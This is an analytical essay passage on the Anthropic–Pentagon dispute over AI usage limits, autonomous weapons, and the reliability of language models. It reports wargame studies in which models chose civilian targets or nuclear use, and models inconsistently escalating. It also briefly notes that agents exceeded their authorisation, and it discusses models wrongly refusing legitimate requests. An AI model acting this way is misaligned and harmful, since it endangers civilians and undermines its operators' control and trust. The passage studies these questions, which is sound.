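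The crew is in equal danger in all three cases, which is the best argument for ignoring motive. But the navy knew about the second model's limit before going to sea, so it could have tested the model, given the work to a different one or refused to buy it. It could not have taken these precautions against a defect it did not know existed, which is why a government needs special powers against sabotage.

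Disclosure helps less when the buyer is a contractor. The navy may not know that a contractor's software includes a model with a limit, even if the supplier told the contractor. The department could reduce this serious problem by making contractors disclose the models they use and the limits attached to them. Henderson's reading therefore seems to fit a statute about supply-chain security better, though the change from "adversary" to "person" makes the majority's reading of the words plausible.

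### Speech or contract terms?

The two courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted, and different statutory wording cannot explain that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a serious penalty, but found "no causal connection" between them. It concluded that Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed.

The timing does not show whether Anthropic's refusal of the new clause or its public criticism of the department led to the designation, because in February it was doing both. The government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the designation came only after it refused the clause. But as Lin noted, the company had also kept its usage limits for two years without being punished.

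Michael's memo is better evidence, and it lists hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had increased, so it is hard to accept that the speech played no part. It is more plausible that Hegseth would have designated the company anyway. He had told it privately on 24 February that refusing the clause would lead to a designation, although newspapers were already reporting the dispute by then.

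### What remains in force

Lin entered final judgment and vacated the first designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) reported. Her permanent injunction also stops most of the agencies that Anthropic sued from carrying out Trump's order to drop the company's products. The second designation remains in force. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, which the government opposes, and no decision had been reported by early December. Such petitions rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

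Civilian agencies quickly began removing Anthropic's products. Within hours of Trump's order on 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude and the GSA suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and others followed. Lin's preliminary injunction on 26 March restored the earlier position, without obliging anyone to use Claude. In April, according to news reports she cites, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model weeks after Hegseth had declared the company a risk.

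On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. Reports of continued use in late September suggest that it missed the deadline. The department said in October that it had stopped using them, but Michael gave a narrower answer in November, and it remains unclear whether some non-combat use continues. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But in the California case the government argued that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and Lin said her injunction was the reason they had not.

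Contractors also have to work out what the designation requires of them. Some contracts include standard clauses under the 2018 act, which may require a company to find and report any Anthropic product in its government work, and to stop using it there if the department orders this. Before either ruling, the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported that the government had issued no exclusion order under the act. But an alert published in the National Law Review after the September ruling advises contractors to treat "the Anthropic FASCSA order" as an active requirement. The government may have issued an order in the meantime, or the alert may be using "order" to mean the designation. A cautious contractor will probably stop using Claude in either case.

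### What other suppliers risk

Before the September ruling, a supplier that insisted on a usage limit mainly risked losing the contract. It now also risks being excluded from national security work it does through other companies. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's wider ban, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic is an interested party, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the estimate.

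The majority's reasoning may apply even more easily to suppliers that run their own models. OpenAI hosts its models in the cloud, updates its own filters and claims full discretion over them, so it has more power to "deny" a function during an operation than Anthropic had. Google is less exposed because it agreed to adjust its filters on request and gave up any veto. OpenAI is protected mostly because it accepted the clause and the Pentagon is satisfied with it for now. That could change if the two disagree about what the contract permits.

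The same reasoning could apply to suppliers outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the D.C. Circuit accepted both findings in Anthropic's case with little scrutiny, so a supplier cannot count on these requirements for much protection.

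## The case for lifting suppliers' limits

Even if the law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier over its usage limits, it may still be wrong to demand that suppliers have none. Officials have given four main reasons for the demand: some attacks are too fast for people to handle, rivals will field autonomous weapons anyway, elected governments should control the use of force, and troops need tools that will not refuse. Each reason is partly true, but most of them justify a weaker demand than a contract clause with no usage limits.

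### Speed

1. Some attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each response.
2. Only a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself can stop such an attack.
3. A supplier that forbids autonomous weapons withholds AI that the military needs for this defence.
4. The military should therefore have the AI without that limit.

Under Secretary Michael made this argument in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He imagined a barrage of hypersonic missiles that leaves the defenders 90 seconds to act. Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, would shoot at the missiles partly from space, where stationing people is impractical. AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon to suit the missile's path.

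His figure of 90 seconds is plausible. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres per second. Michael gave no detection distance, but assuming radar detects the missile 150 kilometres away, it arrives about 88 seconds later. The defenders cannot spend all of that time deciding. The durations in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
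|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile at 150 km | 0 | 88 |
| Radar confirms its path | 10 | 78 |
| Software rules out a decoy and picks an interceptor | 3 | 75 |
| Interceptor flies to the missile | 40 | 35 |

An alert crew could approve one shot in 35 seconds, but if twenty missiles arrive together, the crew has less than two seconds for each. Detecting the missiles at twice the distance would raise that to only about six seconds, so a person probably can't approve each response to a barrage.

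A crew could instead approve the defence in advance, as a ship's crew does when it switches its gun to automatic mode. This works because almost no civilian object flies towards a base at 1.7 kilometres per second. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes Michael as calling the risk low because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His second example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised weapons of that kind from senior review. A Golden Dome interceptor would probably need the review because it would protect a country rather than a single base.

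Much of this reasoning does not apply to offence. An attacker can usually choose when to strike, and the target is often on the ground among civilian vehicles and buildings. Some targets, such as mobile launchers, may drive away before anyone approves the shot. More often, though, the problem is that the enemy has jammed the radio link or that there are more drones than operators.

Ukraine's experience suggests that a much narrower kind of autonomy solves a good part of the jamming problem. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, found that software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. An army then needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. CSIS relied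 on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in high figures. An operator can choose the target before the software takes over, so an army can get this benefit without letting a machine select targets. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons of this sort.

Missile defence also probably does not need a large language model. Telling a warhead from a decoy means interpreting radar and infrared measurements, and a small program trained for that one task is likely to be faster and easier to test than a model that writes its answer piece by piece. Michael spoke of "AI" in general and did not explain why it would have to be Claude. A language model could still help engineers write the defensive software, or help commanders position their interceptors before an attack. It is unclear whether Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would have prevented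 such work.

Another weakness of Michael's examples is that, by his own account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both the missile barrage and the laser. He objected that he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, and that Anthropic wanted a call each time, which the company denies. Neither side wanted to leave a base undefended, so the dispute about missile defence was mostly about how exceptions should work.

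### Rivals

1. Rivals are fielding weapons that select their own targets, and American restraint will not stop them.
2. A force without such weapons will be at a serious disadvantage.
3. Suppliers' limits prevent the United States from building them, or slow it down.
4. The government should therefore remove the limits.

In the best documented attack, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to that station but let its software choose what to hit. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and never reached a tank.

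Much of the evidence comes from other Russian drones. Investigators found that these contained small Nvidia computers but no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are the first victims") points out that missing antennas prove little, because a drone can also follow a programmed route. Unencrypted code listing the kinds of objects to attack is better evidence. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type if the findings are confirmed.

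The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, somewhat overstates this evidence. A person had chosen the petrol station, and the software chose an object within it. Under the Pentagon's directive, the tanks at a single station are arguably a "specific target group" that the operator had already selected. That argument would fail if the drone could have attacked anything in the area that looked like a tank.

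In December, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) relays his account, including his warning that automatic target recognition still makes many errors. "AI-equipped" does not necessarily mean that the drone selects its target.

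Russian developers' plans are more ambitious than what anyone has confirmed in use. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation from November, traces patents for recognising military vehicles and a drone maker's talks about guidance software. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. The patents and talks show intentions, and the intelligence reports come from a party to the war. The investigation notes that American Tomahawk missiles navigated by images of the terrain in the 1980s, so a camera and a computer in a missile do not prove that it picks its own target.

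The evidence on Ukraine is mixed. CSIS, whose examples include operations in 2024, found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that locate, select and engage targets independently. Ukraine announced in 2026 that it had captured a position using only drones and ground robots, but people can control such machines remotely, so this did not establish autonomy either. In May, however, analysts told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves after launch (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, said that Ukraine can send hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the Russian military targets they find.

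If no operator confirms those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Brown's description suggests this but does not establish it. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expected operators to remain necessary even in the medium term. He also described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where the drone then searches for its target alone, so an army can need operators even for a weapon that selects its own targets.

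No autonomous attack by China has been publicly confirmed, and its armed forces have not fought a major war in decades. The public record is mainly research, procurement and company announcements, such as those on the armed forces' work with DeepSeek's models. Michael said that China could give its drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. That is likely, but it does not show that China has put such weapons into service.

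So the claim about rivals is probably true of Russia on a small scale and unproven for China, the rival Michael mentions most. Ukraine may have gone at least as far as Russia, but it is an American partner.

### The American command and its budget

On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to spread robotic and autonomous systems across the armed forces. He argued that the technology was advancing faster than the department could buy it, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). An interim team, Project Agincourt, will prepare the command for a year. It will test systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat.

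The team issued a memo on 30 November with a tight schedule, which aims for a nominee for commander by 7 January and an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the memo says the secretary can delegate his existing powers if no legislation passes. Defense Daily described support for the command in the annual defence bill as tenuous.

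Funding is also uncertain. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025, started with $225 million. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, about 243 times its starting budget and more than the request for the Marine Corps. Other accounts give $53.6 billion for what seems to be largely the same programme. In October, Hegseth said roughly $50 billion would come from a separate $350 billion spending package that Congress had not approved, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

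These sums are a poor measure of spending on weapons that select targets. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. Only $4.5 billion, or about 8%, is for "collaborative autonomy". Some of the other money may also pay for autonomous weapons, but unmanned systems include drones flown by remote pilots.

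Congress has so far offered much less. In November, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion package "is not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Michael has said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones if Congress rejects the larger package.

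For now, Congress is a much larger obstacle to the programme than any AI supplier. The Russian drones also suggest that an army can build such a weapon without a frontier language model. Their computers are civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it cannot track where resellers send them. If Russia can make such a weapon from cheap parts and image-recognition software, Anthropic's refusal does little to prevent the United States from doing the same.

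A defender of the rivals argument could answer that the advantage will come from coordination. An army that fields a hundred thousand drones needs software to divide up the work, follow the battle and change the plan, and a general model may turn out to be good at that. This is plausible, and it is a better reason to want frontier models than anything on the battlefield so far. But Google, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the argument needs evidence that Claude would be better at this task than their models. It also needs evidence that present models are reliable enough to keep a swarm from attacking the wrong targets.

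### Authority

1. In a democracy, people who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces use force.
2. A supplier's limit gives part of that decision to executives who do not answer to voters.
3. Suppliers should therefore accept every use that the law permits.

Michael's account of Anthropic's original contract is good evidence that a supplier's terms can restrict ordinary military work. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He said such a contract would suit an insurance company. His complaint about the terms as he described them was reasonable, though Anthropic later agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

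In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue more generally that an officer who approves every action can still lack real control if a supplier has already determined which options the software will offer. A supplier can narrow a commander's choices unintentionally, by writing its policy for ordinary business customers.

Declining to sell the military something is still different from commanding it. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own model, so the Pentagon could use other tools, including another company's AI. Rosen points out that when the administration stopped accepting those limits, it could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Amodei himself maintains that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

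In practice, a buyer may have few suppliers to choose from. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude was one of the few language models cleared for certain classified systems. A limit on Claude could then restrict the military as a whole, but this concern became much weaker in May, once the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies.

The argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve each operation, because that would put a company in the chain of command. A limit the supplier states before the sale is more like a product specification, which the buyer can reject.

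It is also unclear why "elected government" should mean the Pentagon alone. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" requirement in a memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Rosen considers contracts a poor substitute for proper governance. Her criticism applies to Anthropic's limits and equally to OpenAI's safeguards, which the company and the Pentagon negotiated quickly, privately and without congressional oversight.

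The Pentagon's defenders can reply that Congress could have banned autonomous weapons and has not. They can also point to existing rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American policy and law essentially require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system.

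But legislators often take years to act on a new technology, so their silence is weak evidence that they approve of a particular use. The Cipher Brief reports that the Republican chairs of both armed services committees cautioned against a major shift towards autonomous warfare without a clear strategy for ethical and operational oversight. If the main concern is democratic control, a statute would be better than a company's policy or a secretary's memorandum. Until Congress passes one, the authority argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but it does not oblige Anthropic to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

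### Dependable supply

1. Troops need to know that a tool will work throughout an operation.
2. A model with a supplier's limits may refuse a task, or the supplier may withdraw it.
3. An "all lawful uses" clause removes this danger.
4. The military should therefore buy only models that come with the clause.

Michael made the first point when he said he needed a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". He took Anthropic's disputed exchange with Palantir about the Maduro raid as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw Claude or block a future operation. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that he also worried a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed about how much weight to give these fears.

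The third step is the weak one. A clause removes the supplier's contractual ground for objecting to a lawful use, which has some value. But it does not fix a model that refuses too often, and it would not stop a rogue developer, who would be breaking the supplier's rules anyway. It also does not help if the company fails or the data centre loses power. A written limit is probably easier to plan for than any other way a model might fail troops.

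Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. In their design, the state owns the software that assigns tasks to models, checks the answers, keeps records and decides what needs approval. Every model gives its answers in a common format, so another model can replace it. The military chooses when to change versions, can return to an earlier one, and can work in a reduced mode when no suitable model is available. Wei and Shu suggest testing whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it is not evidence that the design works in combat.

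Adding a second model can reduce wrongful refusals, but it helps less if both models tend to refuse the same requests. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in 50 legitimate requests, and a second model with the same rate takes over whenever the first refuses. If their refusals are unrelated, both will refuse only one legitimate request in 2,500. But suppliers train models in similar ways, so the refusals may well coincide. If the second model refuses half of the requests that the first wrongly refused, both will refuse one in 100, which is half the rate of a single model.

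Keeping models replaceable also takes time and money. The estimate that certifying a replacement for Claude would take 12 to 18 months suggests that the military would have to prepare the second model before needing it. Wei and Shu's design would not make supply dependable for autonomous weapons, because it does not allow a model's output to trigger an attack directly. It would protect the Pentagon's analysts and planners but exclude a model that directs an unsupervised swarm.

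Agreed exceptions would be a less drastic solution than lifting the limits entirely. A contract can define them by category, as Directive 3000.09 does for exemptions from its own review, so nobody would have to list every future use, which Michael rightly says is impossible for a department of three million people. The contract could permit any weapon that engages only incoming missiles, drones and shells, without a call to the supplier. That would cover the missile barrage and the laser over the base. For doubtful cases during an operation, the contract could let the military go ahead and the supplier object afterwards.

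Such a contract would address most of Michael's complaint about delay. The parties would still have to decide whether the exceptions cover a commander sending armed drones to hunt for targets on the ground without supervision.

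## Are present models reliable enough to start an attack?

Exceptions for missile defence would leave open the harder case of a commercial model searching for targets on the ground without supervision. Amodei opposed that use in February, mainly because "frontier AI systems", the most capable general models of the time, "are simply not reliable enough". He also argued that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot match the critical judgment of trained troops.

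A source close to Anthropic said that models behave unpredictably in situations that are new to them, and that in a weapon this could lead to friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). The source called this a product safety judgment and said that Anthropic was not accusing the Pentagon of planning such a use.

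Amodei's objection is to the models of early 2026, so it might not apply to better ones. But he did not say how reliable a model would have to be, and he cited no test results in his statement. Without a threshold, he and the Pentagon could disagree about whether a model is ready even if they agreed on every measurement of its reliability.

A company that calls its own product inadequate is usually more believable than one that praises it, because the admission can cost it sales. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, so its claim about Claude needs independent evidence.

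Software can attack the wrong target because it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or because it recognises the bus and attacks it anyway. Public studies of language models are almost entirely about the second failure.

### Choosing civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how often language models choose legally protected targets. Each simulation was an air conflict among six fictional countries, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The menu had five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, which can serve both civilians and armed forces.

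Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. To estimate the harm from a strike, he averaged the civilian casualties of three real attacks on the same type of target.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
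| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Estimated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

In each simulation, six countries can each take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, which makes up to 252 choices. A program that picked at random would choose about 42 civilian strikes, and all three models chose far fewer. But the menu named the targets, so misidentification cannot explain a strike on the hospital.

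Models that made one civilian strike in a simulation also tended to make more. Dividing the average number of civilian strikes by the share of simulations that had any gives roughly five per affected simulation for every model. The estimated harm per strike rose as the simulations went on, which is a concern for any plan to let a model run a long operation by itself.

The dual-use strikes are weaker evidence of a problem, because attacking a bridge or a power plant can be lawful. Drinkall treats them as a grey zone that requires careful judgment about proportionality.

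He acknowledges the study's limits. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. He used the public versions of the models, not ones adapted for military work. The samples were also small. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini is statistically clear.

The models Drinkall tested are also old now. OpenAI has moved from GPT-4o through the GPT-5 series to GPT-6 Astra, which it began to roll out in September 2026, so his percentages do not show how often present models fail. His finding that models differ from one another may stay relevant for longer. Llama chose a civilian target in four times as many simulations as Gemini, which suggests that a military that changes supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026, cannot assume that the new model will behave like the old one.

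### Escalation in wargames

Researchers began to publish wargames with language models in earnest in 2024. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations and found that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Companies have since replaced those models several times, so these results are mostly outdated. Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of how recent models behave.

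*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the model whose action it had replaced.

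All three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86%, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

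GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant to reliability because it changed when games had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its games against the others. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would also have expected restraint.

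As Payne notes, these rates of nuclear use are remarkably high by historical standards. But real leaders face consequences that players in a game do not, and people might also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in reality. Each deadline also had its own scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test on a much larger scale. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text included sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each of the 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet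 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

More troublingly, a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, some of a model's answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one.

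Some of this inconsistency arose because the researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the models' answers, and because they shuffled the order of the options each time. An engineer could reduce the randomness, but that would not make the answers better. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The models also gave different advice to different countries. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues do not call it a bias, because their scenarios have no correct answers and they did not collect human answers for comparison. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions imitate real decisions poorly.

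The results of both studies matter more for a language model that turns a commander's general order into attacks than for weapons that find their own targets, which neither study is about. A drone that looks for tanks does not decide whether to threaten nuclear war, but the language model would have to judge how far to go. If the model's answer can change when nothing relevant has changed, the commander cannot know in advance what the order will lead to.

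Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were not their makers' strongest models when Payne published, and neither study covers the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026. Newer models may do better, but greater ability does not guarantee it. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents running on their models had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

### The review of ten Pentagon projects

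If outsiders cannot test the newest models in military use, the Pentagon has to test them itself. The October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives some idea of how well equipped the Pentagon is to do that.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

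KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. This may not be a bad sign, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some, and the other four teams may not have looked. It is more worrying that three officials were uncertain about monitoring after deployment, because without monitoring, a fault that appears only in the field could go unnoticed.

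GAO also examined the department's general preparations. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council in which the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

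The survey is too small to estimate a percentage for the whole department. Four of the ten projects did not match the department's principles. Even if GAO had drawn the projects at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO selected them instead, so the real uncertainty is larger. The officials also reported on their own work.

The survey's main limitation is that it measured whether projects followed procedures, not how well their systems performed. A project can satisfy every principle and still produce a weapon that hits the wrong vehicles. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Pentagon AI is unreliable, though it is better evidence that the department might not notice unreliable systems.

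Another GAO report covers the Pentagon's weapons testing in general. It found that policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

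### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Good test results can also mislead, because the same detector can make many more mistakes in one place than in another. Suppose the software on a group of drones examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. If it recognises 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will flag 95 lawful targets and 99 other objects.

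Suppose drone software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, and flags 95% of the targets and 1% of the other objects. It will flag 95 targets and 99 objects that are not targets. If the drones attack everything it flags, more than half of their attacks will be on the wrong object.

The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, because it classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Most of those are ordinary objects that it leaves alone. But the commander needs to know what share of the flagged objects are targets, which depends heavily on how common targets are.

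| Targets among 10,000 objects | Targets found | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

The top row might describe an armoured column on a road that civilians have abandoned, and the bottom row a few rocket launchers hidden in a busy province. The software is the same in both. This is another reason the size of the search area matters. Widening it from the road to the province adds many civilian trucks and perhaps no launchers.

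In missile defence, the share would be high even for a mediocre detector, because so few civilian objects fly that fast.

Engineers can set the software to flag fewer objects. If it flagged only 0.1% of the objects that aren't targets, the 99 mistakes in the middle row would fall to about ten. But a stricter detector usually misses more targets too, perhaps finding 80 instead of 95. Many commanders would accept that tradeoff near a town, but it would be a bad one for a ship under attack. No single level of reliability suits every weapon, which is as much a problem for Amodei's claim as for the Pentagon's.

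### How much testing a claim needs

If the Pentagon wants to show that a system attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attacks, even a long series of successful trials may be weaker evidence than it seems.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a worse system has a smaller chance. So 3,000 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

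To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need at least about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 without a failure.

By this standard, the studies of language models are tiny. If one of Drinkall's models had avoided civilian targets in all 30 of its simulations, that would have shown only that it chooses a civilian target in fewer than about 10% of such simulations.

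The trials must also be independent. Three thousand pictures of the same tank from one flight are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Failures that come in clusters, like the civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations, also reduce the number of independent trials.

More fundamentally, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three thousand trials without a failure in a summer desert are weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a snowy town where the enemy has parked its launchers next to ambulances. If the Pentagon wants the same assurance for each of ten kinds of terrain, it needs about 30,000 trials. It also has to expect the enemy to study the weapon and deliberately create conditions that nobody tested. This gives some support to the source close to Anthropic, who was particularly worried about novel situations.

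Simulations make many trials affordable and can include situations too dangerous to stage. But mistakes in the simulated world also affect the test results. If the programmers forgot that farmers cover their tractors with camouflage nets, the software could pass every simulated test and still attack real tractors.

When a model is replaced, the old test results may not apply to the new one. To repeat 3,000 trials within Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models, testers would need to run 100 a day under realistic conditions and investigate every failure. This is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible with real drones on a range.

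Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that appropriate human judgment over a military AI system requires thoroughly understanding its operating boundaries through development, testing and training. In practice, testers should report where and against what the system works, and the commander should not use it elsewhere. Nobody has yet publicly defined those boundaries for a general language model.

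### Comparing machines with people

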